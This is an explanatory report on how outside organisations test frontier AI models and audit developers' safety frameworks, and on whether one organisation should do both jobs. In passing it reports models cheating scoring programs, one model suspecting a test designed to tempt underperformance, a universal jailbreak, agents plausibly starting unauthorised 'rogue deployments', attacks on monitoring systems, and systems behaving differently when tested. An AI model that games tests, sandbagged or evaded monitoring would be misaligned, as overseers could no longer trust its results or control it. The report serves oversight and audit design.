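# Independence and structure of third-party AI testing and audit organisations

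## Testing what a model can do and auditing what a company does

In third-party assessment of artificial intelligence, outside organisations examine AI companies and the models they build. This involves two different jobs. In dangerous-capability testing, testers run experiments on a model to find out whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a computer network or by acting against the intentions of the company that trained it. In a compliance audit, auditors check whether a company's practices meet a stated standard, which may be a law, a contract or the company's own safety rules. In this report, "assessor" means either a tester or an auditor, and "developer" means the company being examined.

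Many leading developers have written their own safety rules, usually called safety frameworks. A typical framework lists the abilities the developer considers dangerous, the tests it will run for them and the protections it will add if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, and that outsiders, and often the company's own board, cannot easily tell whether it is followed. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that will require large developers to undergo independent audits. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as a shift from requiring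 companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that the processes work as intended.

People use the terms "audit" and "evaluation" inconsistently. The standfirst of CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) refers to "mandatory AI audits, conducted by AI evaluators", which conflates auditing a company with testing a model. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the speaker complains that people use "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. A legislator who votes for an "audit" could therefore get a thorough inspection of a company's paperwork without any testing of the model.

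### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. In its safety framework, it has committed to test before release whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and to add safeguards before the public gets access if the model completes more than 40% of a set of attack tasks. The company and the figures are invented, but the procedure follows what developers and assessors have described.

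A tester first needs access to the model, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who receives their models and in what form. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of a model under non-disclosure agreements, in some cases with the safety training reduced and the model's written reasoning visible. The reduced safety training matters because a tester can't measure a model's skill at break-ins if it refuses to attempt one.

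The next step is elicitation, the attempt to draw out the model's best performance. To work through a long task, a model needs software called a harness, which supplies tools, tracks progress and lets the model retry after a mistake. The model also needs a budget, which testers count in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Suppose our tester's first run, with a plain harness and a small budget, produces a score of 31%. The tester then builds a better harness, multiplies the budget by ten and gets 46%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget on one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of that range. OpenAI advises reporting the score as a lower bound in such cases.

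Scoring takes longer than counting successes because some successes are fake. A model may find the answer file or exploit a fault in the scoring program, and get credit without doing the task. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from such tricks, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Scores can also be too low, when tasks are broken or a model underperforms on purpose. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, namely that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was being tested. Our imaginary tester reads the transcripts, disallows a few successes and settles on 44%.

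The tester then reports to the developer, and perhaps to the public, that the model scored above the developer's own threshold. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside testers publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The auditor arrives later, perhaps months later, and works from the safety framework. It turns the cyberattack commitment into questions that records can answer. Was a test done, and was it finished before the release date? Did the tester have the model that the company later shipped, or something close to it? Who saw the 44% result, and what did they decide? When did the safeguards go live? The auditor collects the tester's report, the approval emails and the system logs, and interviews the manager who ran the release. It finds that the safeguards went live four days after the public got access. The developer broke its commitment, even if no one was harmed and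 the safeguards have worked since.

The auditor did not attack anything or assess whether 40% was a sensible threshold. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company keeps to its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough for the risk. A developer with a lax framework and a dangerous model can pass a compliance review, while a stricter competitor with a safer model fails.

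The tester's finished product is the 44% score, which the auditor uses as one piece of evidence among several. If the tester had stopped at 31%, the auditor would have found that the test was done on time, the score was below the threshold and no safeguards were due. Every document would have been genuine, and the auditor would have judged the company compliant. To catch the tester's mistake, the auditor would have needed to know enough about elicitation to ask what harness and budget the tester used.

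A similar gap appeared in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5. The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish what the company changed before release, but testers would have to attack the model again to find out whether the change worked.

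### Producing facts and weighing them

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, proposed a clearer way to divide the field, into fact generation and evidence analysis. Organisations that generate facts run experiments to learn something nobody knew before, while those that analyse evidence judge what a body of facts, mostly produced by others, shows about risk. He finds it "pretty weird" that well-known papers on AI auditing so often treat the two as one activity, and he doubts that one organisation should do both.

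His post includes a table that sorts real projects. It covers reviews that METR has written of developers' work, and scorecards of companies such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It also records whether an assessor's conclusion leans on company secrets that the reader never sees. A selection:

| Project | Kind of work | Conclusion leans on undisclosed company facts? |
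|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Fact generation | No |
| Penetration testing, in which outside experts try to break a developer's security | Fact generation | Yes |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Evidence analysis | Yes |
| The safety index of the Future of Life Institute | Evidence analysis | No |
| Compliance reviews as Homewood and colleagues propose them | Evidence analysis | Yes |
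| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Both | Slightly |

Dangerous-capability testing is entirely fact generation, while compliance auditing is one kind of evidence analysis. METR did another kind in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report by assessing an argument about risk, with no set of rules to check it against. METR lists several such reviews among its publications. The same month, it published a summary of its recommendations on gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make these models by training them further. It ran that training itself, because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure, and invited outsiders to criticise the method and results over several weeks. Some of their criticisms changed the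 final experiments.

The Frontier Risk Report shows one organisation doing both kinds of work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents. According to METR, the companies could approve which of their secrets appeared in the public version but had no editorial control over it.

Even expert reviewers can learn only so much from documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says in its guide to third-party assessments that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it behaves under stress. It also says that reviewers who do no hands-on testing cannot match a dedicated attack exercise at finding new ways to get past safeguards. The Forum is probably right about these limits, although it is writing for its own members,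 who have some interest in keeping assessment technical and voluntary, and its guide does not cover regulatory compliance.

### What a compliance review involves

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on checking whether a developer follows its safety framework, so they wrote some. They call a voluntary check against a company's own policy a "review" and a more formal check, typically against legal obligations, an "audit". Both are compliance audits in the broad sense.

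An audit starts with turning the company's promises into things a person can check. One sample objective is that a model's safety case, the written argument that it is safe enough to deploy, should stay accurate after deployment. A reviewer can mark each control under that objective yes or no: two staff members are assigned to monitor the safety case, the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents, and the company reviews its threat model every quarter. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations. A less laborious method is to grade the sentences of the framework as written. A more laborious one is to score each process on a five-level maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized".

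Auditing a company against its policy as written works badly where the wording commits the company to nothing. Anthropic's 2025 framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, and no records could show a breach of that. Homewood and colleagues would like developers to write conditional commitments instead, stating what they will do if a specified event occurs.

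The evidence for an audit can be sorted into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show that the processes exist. Operational sources show what people do from day to day, which the reviewer learns by interviewing staff or following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs, test results and the reviewer's own experiments on the model. Each deeper tier gives more confidence but exposes more of the company's secrets. Employees who fear retaliation, or who stand to gain from a successful release, may keep quiet in interviews.

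A developer's press release could use the phrase "independently reviewed" for very different kinds of audit. In the most modest version, an accounting firm reads structural documents and the developer announces that a review took place. Nuclear power has a similar arrangement, in which the findings of the industry's peer reviews stay confidential but a plant may disclose that it had one. In the most demanding version, the reviewer uses all four tiers every year, the developer publishes a summary, and certain work cannot proceed until the company complies in key areas.

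Because the scheme's technical tier includes experiments by the reviewer, a thorough auditor ends up either doing some dangerous-capability testing or hiring someone who can.

### What there is to audit against

A compliance audit requires a well-defined set of acceptable practices, and for a while there were hardly any standards to supply one. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an early framework from Apollo Research by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, describes compliance audits as ideal where possible but, in many areas, "at present inappropriate since standards are still emerging". If nobody yet knows which practices make a model safe, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures and still learn very little about the danger.

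They broadened "auditing" to include testing models for dangerous abilities, alongside audits of security, deployment, training design and governance. They arrived at these five categories by working backwards from harm. What a system does depends on its abilities and on what it can access, such as the internet, and both depend on the developer's earlier decisions. A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can do so once it can browse to a calculator, and a model's capacity for harm can grow in the same way without retraining. They therefore wanted an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's access.

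The standards and guidance issued since then mainly cover how to assess a model, and are much less help to an auditor deciding how much danger is acceptable. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. In the same month the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved a general framework for assessing large models, with criteria for performance, reliability and security, as CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* reported. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators.

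For criteria, the auditor relies on statutes and the developer's own framework, and the frameworks remain uneven. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing resources cover both how a company builds a system and what the system then does. Apollo's objection is therefore weaker than it was, but it still has some force. An auditor can now check whether a developer ran a test before a certain date and acted on the score, but where the framework sets no threshold for action, the auditor must either invent one or report that it cannot reach a conclusion.

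### Independence and the self-review threat

Financial auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An assessor is independent in fact if its judgement is free of bias, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see no reason to suspect bias. Either can exist without the other. A tester whose contract lets the developer approve its publications may write what it would have written anyway, but readers cannot confirm that. METR's terms for its Frontier Risk Report let companies withhold secrets but not edit conclusions, which gives readers less reason to suspect bias.

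The appearance of independence matters in this field because so much of the evidence is confidential. A regulator or customer who reads "we examined the records and found no breach" cannot check the records and has to decide whether to believe the people who did.

The self-review threat, another idea from accounting, is the danger that an assessor goes easy on its own work. Suppose the developer in the imagined release also hires its tester to audit the framework. One of the audit questions is whether the pre-release test was sound. If the tester had stopped at 31%, it would have to write, in a report that regulators may read, that its own experiment was too weak and that a dangerous model went out unprotected as a result. It might do so, but even an honest tester could miss the problem, because people who have already decided that a piece of work was adequate are poorly placed to notice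 that it wasn't.

Homewood and colleagues raise a similar worry when they list model evaluations, along with consulting, among the paid services that could bias a reviewer towards wrongly reporting no problems. They suggest choosing a reviewer who sells the developer no such services. The research they cite is about accountants, so we can only guess how strong the effect would be among AI assessors. Their "more ambitious" option pairs an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. That is consistent with their advice only if the evaluation firm on the audit team is not the one whose scores the team must judge, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous work of this kind.

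### Who does the work

The candidates bring very different strengths:

- Specialist testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, know frontier models well, but Homewood and colleagues found in 2025 that they had no experience of compliance reviews.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release where developers allow it.
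- The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have the opposite profile to the specialist testers, with long experience of compliance work and little knowledge of frontier AI.
- AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, mostly check finished products against rules such as New York City's law on bias audits.
- Security firms, such as NCC Group and Mandiant, look for weaknesses in computer systems, and Mandiant now belongs to Google, which is itself a developer.
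- Consulting firms sell advice on strategy and operations and have begun to move in: Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.
- Law firms run internal investigations and can often keep the findings under legal privilege.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, fits none of these. Its founder, Miles Brundage, calls it a kind of think tank for auditing and says it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly" (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*). It has nonetheless run a pilot test on one of Google's Gemini models (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI's founding paper proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for grading how much confidence an audit can give.

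Several of these organisations could also take on one of two newer roles, as independent verification organisations (IVOs) or as embedded evaluators. An IVO is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to verify AI systems against set goals. California and Connecticut both passed laws to create IVOs in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, who wrote the paper, want an IVO to review evidence and also to "conduct or supervise authorized testing", so one organisation would do both jobs. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that people from four outside organisations would take up such posts. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers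 worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted the company's promise of an outside opinion, but also included reports from safety researchers that the programme fell far short of what the company had offered.

A developer facing its first compulsory audit could hire one organisation both to attack its model and to check whether it has kept its promises. It could instead hire a separate organisation for each job, or a public body could test the model while private auditors check the company's records. Which arrangement would give outsiders the best reason to believe the result?

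## The case for separate organisations

People have different reasons for wanting to separate testing from auditing, and how much separation is needed depends on the reason. Two teams within one organisation may be enough if the concern is that the jobs need different skills, but the teams probably need different owners if the concern is that auditors will protect their income or friendships.

### Different skills

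Buck Shlegeris suspects that, in the period of greatest danger, outsiders should generate only a "pretty small subset" of the facts in a risk analysis, and the developer should report the rest. He describes the structure of such an analysis as an "evidence tree". A conclusion such as "this model is safe enough to use inside the company" rests on smaller claims, for example that the model cannot get past the monitoring and that staff read the alerts. Those claims rest on others, down to single experiments and log entries. Whoever judges the whole tree works several steps away from any one experiment and spends most of their time weighing other people's claims. Shlegeris doubts, for instance, that it would help much if the people who try to break into a company's network worked at the organisation that makes the overall assessment.

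One objection to separate organisations is that a judge who cannot run a test cannot tell a weak test from a strong one. A model may get the same low score because it lacks the ability, refused the task, misread a vague instruction or ran out of time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who proposed the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want every auditor to have deep expertise in AI evaluation. They warn that an audit at the lowest of their four levels, which typically lasts a few weeks, will miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that interpreting a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed.

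In its review of the gpt-oss experiments, METR judged OpenAI's tests without running any of its own, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a methodology review. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft paper, a description of its training data and transcripts from tests of another model, then answered their questions in a meeting. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, seven of them about elicitation. It asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to an important biology test, and to show how scores changed as the model used more computing power on each answer. It also asked how often the model refused, so that readers could distinguish unwillingness from inability. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. The urgent request that OpenAI met only in part was for clear criteria for classing a model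 as highly capable. OpenAI said it had thresholds but did not share them, a problem METR could not have solved with more testing skill.

OpenAI hopes to use the same approach for other tests that outsiders would find impractical to run themselves. It would work better if testers routinely published the information reviewers need. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation and industry department (ISED), proposes that they share at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

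Still, METR's reviewers knew what to ask because METR runs such tests itself. The case shows that people can judge a test they didn't run, but they may still need experience of testing, which an audit firm could get by hiring a few former testers. The skills argument is therefore a good reason to have different people run tests and judge them, but a weaker reason to put those people in different organisations.

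### An auditor judging its own test

Suppose a developer hires an outside tester to find out whether a new model can exploit flaws in office software. The developer has promised in its safety framework to add extra safeguards if the model completes more than 40% of the tasks, and to make sure that tests reflect the model's best performance. The tester gives the model a two-line instruction and one attempt at each task, and reports a score of 22%. The developer releases the model without the safeguards. Five months later, a university group tells the same model to write a plan, run its code and read the error messages before trying again, and the model scores 55% on the same tasks.

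At the next annual audit, an auditor from another organisation reads the tester's transcripts, sees that the model stopped at the first error message in many tasks, and asks why the tester never allowed a second attempt. If the tester has no good answer, the auditor reports that the test did not reflect the model's best performance and that the safeguards should probably have been in place at release. The auditor can report this without embarrassment because another organisation made the mistake.

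If the tester is also the auditor, it can go easy on itself without writing anything false. It can spend its limited time checking other commitments, decide that a single attempt was normal practice at the time (a practice it helped to set), or blame the two weeks that the developer allowed for testing, perhaps correctly. If it had used the same two-line instruction for three other developers, it would have another reason not to admit the fault, because it would have to correct those reports too.

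Repeating the test would not help even an honest team much, because the same instruction would produce about 22% again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their second assurance level to reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, to confirm that the company ran them as described. That is a good check on a developer that picked its most favourable results, but it does little to catch a mistake that both runs share.

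A tester's choices can greatly change a result. eWEEK (2026), a technology news site, reported that METR's estimate of the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable, if it counted them as successes. METR disclosed this itself, which is a fair point for those who see no harm in combining the jobs. But it is easier for a tester to disclose a choice when publishing a result than to condemn that choice a year later, after a developer has relied on the result to release a model.

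A better objection follows from Shlegeris's own premise that developers supply most of the facts. If they do, an organisation that both tests and audits will spend most of its audit judging the developer's work and little of it judging its own, so the self-review threat would be real but narrow. Its importance would still depend on which facts the outside testers supply. Developers presumably bring them in for the questions on which developers' own claims are least trusted, so the audit's conclusion could depend heavily on a few outside results.

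### Goodwill and adverse opinions

A tester needs things that only the developer can provide, such as an early copy of the model, a version with its safety training reduced, and an engineer who can explain why a tool keeps failing. Donors fund METR, but developers have given it model access and tokens. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR chose not to cover the general risk of a model sabotaging the laboratory that built it. One reason was that a convincing assessment "may require much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer".

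An auditor sometimes has to publish an adverse opinion, a formal finding that the company has not met the standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors also to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A tester that treated every refusal as a bad sign might be denied access to the company's next model. Thurnherr and colleagues argue more generally that outside evaluators who depend on continuing demand from developers have an incentive to produce favourable assessments.

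In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR is unusually frank about this pressure. It let each of the four participating companies withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its non-public information. METR writes that its need for strong working relationships influenced that choice, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, which were still unflattering. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The concessions look reasonable for a pilot study, but a compliance auditor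 who offered a silent exit would give the company a way to avoid a bad result.

METR made a similar distinction in 2024, when it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had evaluated the models under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and never had access to the final version of GPT-4. It added that its main aim was to develop the science of evaluations and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed. The talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* places even the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers in a "second party" category between a developer's own staff and true third parties.

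Auditors also need developers' cooperation. They have to interview staff and read logs, and a developer that chooses its auditor can choose another one next year. Separating testing from auditing does not change that, but it leaves the auditor with less to lose. A law can make a developer hand over records, but it can hardly make the developer's engineers help a tester who is struggling with an unfamiliar model. In the discussion under his post, Shlegeris says that Redwood, which has reviewed developers' evidence, does not depend much on its official ties to them, and that losing those ties would be "by no means an existential threat".

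The clearest of the five arguments for separate organisations is that two teams in the same organisation share its relationship with the developer. If the auditors publish an adverse opinion, the other team may lose access to the developer's next model.

### Selling the repair

When an auditor finds that a developer's testing is inadequate, the finding creates paid work for someone. If the auditor's firm also sells tests, monitoring tools or advice on repairing safeguards, it has a reason to find faults it can fix and to overlook faults in anything it has already sold to that client. An outsider who reads the finding cannot tell whether either incentive affected it.

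Homewood and colleagues count model evaluations among the services that a reviewer should not also sell to the developer. Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary, but between assurance work and services such as consulting. They put testing on the assurance side because they expect an auditor to run tests as part of the audit. Aidan Homewood is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible if they apply to tests done at different times. A test that the auditor designs during the audit to check a claim is evidence for the audit, whereas one that the developer bought before the audit and relied on when it released the model is part of what the auditor has to judge.

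Banning AI auditors from doing other work could make them more dependent on each client. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that an AI auditor could stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers, and they note that taking on other kinds of work would make it easier.

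Selling other services makes an auditor less dependent on the developers it audits only if other customers buy them. If an auditor earns $1 million from each of four developers, each supplies 25% of its income. If it earns another $6 million from banks and hospitals, each developer's share falls to 10%. If the extra $6 million comes in equal parts from the same four developers, each still supplies 25%, and the auditor also has other sales to each of them that it wants to keep. A rule against selling other services to audit clients would prevent this harmful kind of diversification while still allowing the useful kind.

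### Dividing the secrets

If one organisation tests the model and another reads the company's records, neither holds all the sensitive information. The tester has transcripts that might show how to carry out an attack, but no board minutes. The auditor knows who approved the release and when, but doesn't need to keep a copy of the attack. As an example of the harm one knowledgeable person can do, Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services worker who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the bank Capital One's cloud storage.

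Splitting the work between two organisations probably makes the worst single leak smaller but a leak of some kind more likely. Each organisation has its own laptops and staff, and an intruder can steal something by getting into either one.

A single organisation can also limit which of its staff see confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or see its output, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which company made it. METR also warns staff that confirming a *lack* of access to a model reveals information. Its policy tells them not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons except in official communications. A tester has good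 reason to work this way, but an auditor needs some people who can see across the whole company, and such strict rules would hinder them.

Testers also have information to protect. Shlegeris classifies dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK institute as leading to conclusions that rest partly on facts the assessor does not publish. An obvious example would be the test questions, which lose their value if a developer trains a model on them. A separate auditor would have to see some of this material to judge the test, so the tester would have to trust one more organisation. Secrecy is therefore a reason to control access to the material, but a weak reason for the tester and auditor to have separate owners.

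### Forms of separation

The word "separate" could describe at least four arrangements:

| Form | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams in one organisation | Staff judging their own tests, and secrets spreading between projects | One management, one reputation and one relationship with the developer |
| Separate subsidiaries with one parent | The same, and the mixing of staff, budgets and contracts | A parent that profits when an audit leads to a sale |
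| A ban on doing both jobs for the same client | Self-review, and selling tests to a company under audit | A firm that still needs developers' goodwill for its testing work |
| Separate owners | Shared profits and a shared reputation to protect | Dependence on the same few developers, and possible deals to recommend each other |

A ban on testing and auditing the same client seems to be the best compromise, because a firm could keep both kinds of expertise and use them on different companies. But the ban is hard to apply in such a small field. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. If past testing permanently disqualified an organisation, METR could not audit any of them. A ban that expired after a few years would be more workable, although a developer might still be relying on the old tests when the ban ended.

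METR's recent work with Anthropic shows what such a ban would stop. On 12 March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither project was a compliance audit, and the second doesn't suggest that METR was reluctant to find fault. But an auditor who later had to judge whether that exercise was thorough enough should come from a different organisation.

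In a small market, firms that both test and audit may also be lenient with each other. Suppose there are only two such firms, and each tests for one developer and audits the other developer. Neither firm reviews its own work, but each knows that the other will soon review its tests. Separate owners don't prevent this leniency, but an accreditation body that inspected a sample of audits might.

A tester's independence depends on its contracts as well as its ownership. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for firms to share a review: the developer hires each firm separately, hires them as a consortium, or hires a lead auditor that subcontracts to the others. Under a subcontract, the tester answers to the lead auditor, not the developer, so the developer has less say over what is tested. But the lead auditor then has a stake in defending the tests it commissioned. Brundage and colleagues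 also see a risk that the lead auditor will be an auditor in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

### What separation costs

Using two organisations makes more work for the developer, which has to negotiate two confidentiality agreements, set up secure access twice and explain the same systems to two groups. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level about $1 million or more. A second organisation adds overheads to these sums, which are already large for a small developer, and Homewood and colleagues expect several contracts to cost more to set up than one. They also warn that sharing responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable when a review turns out to be wrong.

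Gaps between what the tester and the auditor examine are more dangerous than the added cost of using two organisations. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. A tester might examine the public version of a model, with its filters on, while the company's own engineers use a version with fewer filters and wider permissions. The tester has fulfilled its contract, and the auditor accepts the satisfactory test report, but nobody examines the riskier system. The same thing can happen if the developer relaxes a filter between the test and the audit.

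Two careful organisations can also mislead the public by relying on each other. For example, the tester might write, "The developer told us that this is the version it will release", and assume that the auditor will check. The auditor might then write, "An independent organisation tested the release version", and assume that the tester already has. Each statement looks reasonable in its own report, but readers would conclude that the release version was tested when neither organisation had checked.

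Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. If the developer hires security testers separately, the lead auditor would still see their findings and look for gaps between their work and the audit. From the second assurance level upwards, auditors would also confirm that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed, and would repeat some of the tests. These remedies are sensible, but an auditor that repeats tests needs access to the model, computing power and people who can get the best performance from it, so it would have to build a small testing organisation of its own.

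## The case for one organisation that does both

Brundage and colleagues agree that a serious auditor needs its own testers, and they would also make that auditor responsible for assessing the rest of the company. They think a developer's risk depends on its models and the systems built around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, which covers both who makes decisions and how staff behave when a deadline is close. An assessor who examines only one of these can judge it correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk.

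A hypothetical case shows how the three are connected. A developer tells its auditor that it trained two large models this year. The auditor adds up the computing time spent on training and on serving customers, and can account for 80% of the developer's computing capacity. Idle machines and failed runs explain another 12%. The last 8% could be poor bookkeeping or a model that nobody mentioned. In an interview, an engineer says that a research team has been training a coding model for internal use, which nobody thought of as a product. The auditor now has another model to test, which a testing contract signed in January would not have listed.

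Tracing computing use like this is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at their lower assurance levels to rely on what the developer tells them. But the case shows why they want auditors to be free to change the scope of their work as they learn more.

### How a sound test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error. The first, portfolio blindness, comes from auditing the most visible model. For example, an auditor finds the public chatbot well protected, but the developer has also tuned a version for one large customer, which runs it in its own data centre with looser filters.

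Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A month after the test, the developer might turn on web search, or start sending some users to a version with a weaker filter at busy times of day. The test result was accurate at the time, but it would no longer describe what people are using.

Safe parts can also add up to an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to plan a break-in but answer six harmless-looking questions sent from six accounts by one person, who then puts the plan together. Attackers have already split up requests in this way. Judging the parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls may make a model with alarming abilities fairly safe to use.

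The fourth error is a mismatch between security boundaries. A developer may guard its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but keep the model's weights on poorly protected servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the tester examined. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

A narrow audit can disappoint even when the technology is much simpler. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow audit is also easier to cheat. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only when their software detected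 an emissions test. An assessor who only runs tests sees what the developer has prepared for them, but reading deployment logs and talking to engineers gives some chance of noticing that a system behaves differently in use.

These are good reasons to have one judge who sees the whole company, but weaker reasons for that judge to run the tests, since Shlegeris's evidence analysts would also look at the whole company, using facts that others had produced. Having its own testers helps an auditor most when it finds a gap in the evidence. It could start examining the unlisted coding model that week, while an auditor without testers would have to ask the developer for a test, find a tester whose contract covered it, or report that the question was still open.

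### Four levels of assurance

The auditor does technical work and examines the organisation at all four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Access | Testing | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model, with visible reasoning and filters that the auditor can switch off; some internal documents | A few weeks of tests for dangerous abilities and some attempts to defeat the safeguards | Possible already |
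| 2, moderate | A partial view of the model's workings; full safety cases, decision records and computing records; interviews across several departments | Months of heavier attacks, checks for deliberate underperformance, and repeats of some of the developer's own tests | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | The weights of every model, the training data, and any system, decision or relevant member of staff | Several years of automated monitoring, with research into the models' internal workings | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
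| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and buildings, with inspections at short notice | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception, including attacks on the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An auditor at level 1 can conclude little more than that it found nothing alarming in the time it had, and that conclusion goes out of date quickly. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It can catch sloppy work and selectively reported results, but it still assumes that the developer isn't lying and that the samples it checked are representative. A level 3 audit should expose most attempts at concealment. Brundage and colleagues call level 4 "treaty-grade" because they have in mind agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

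They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible at the time, and guessed that either could cost several million dollars a year. Much of the difficulty is that the auditor has to know it has seen everything that matters, when a member of staff can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

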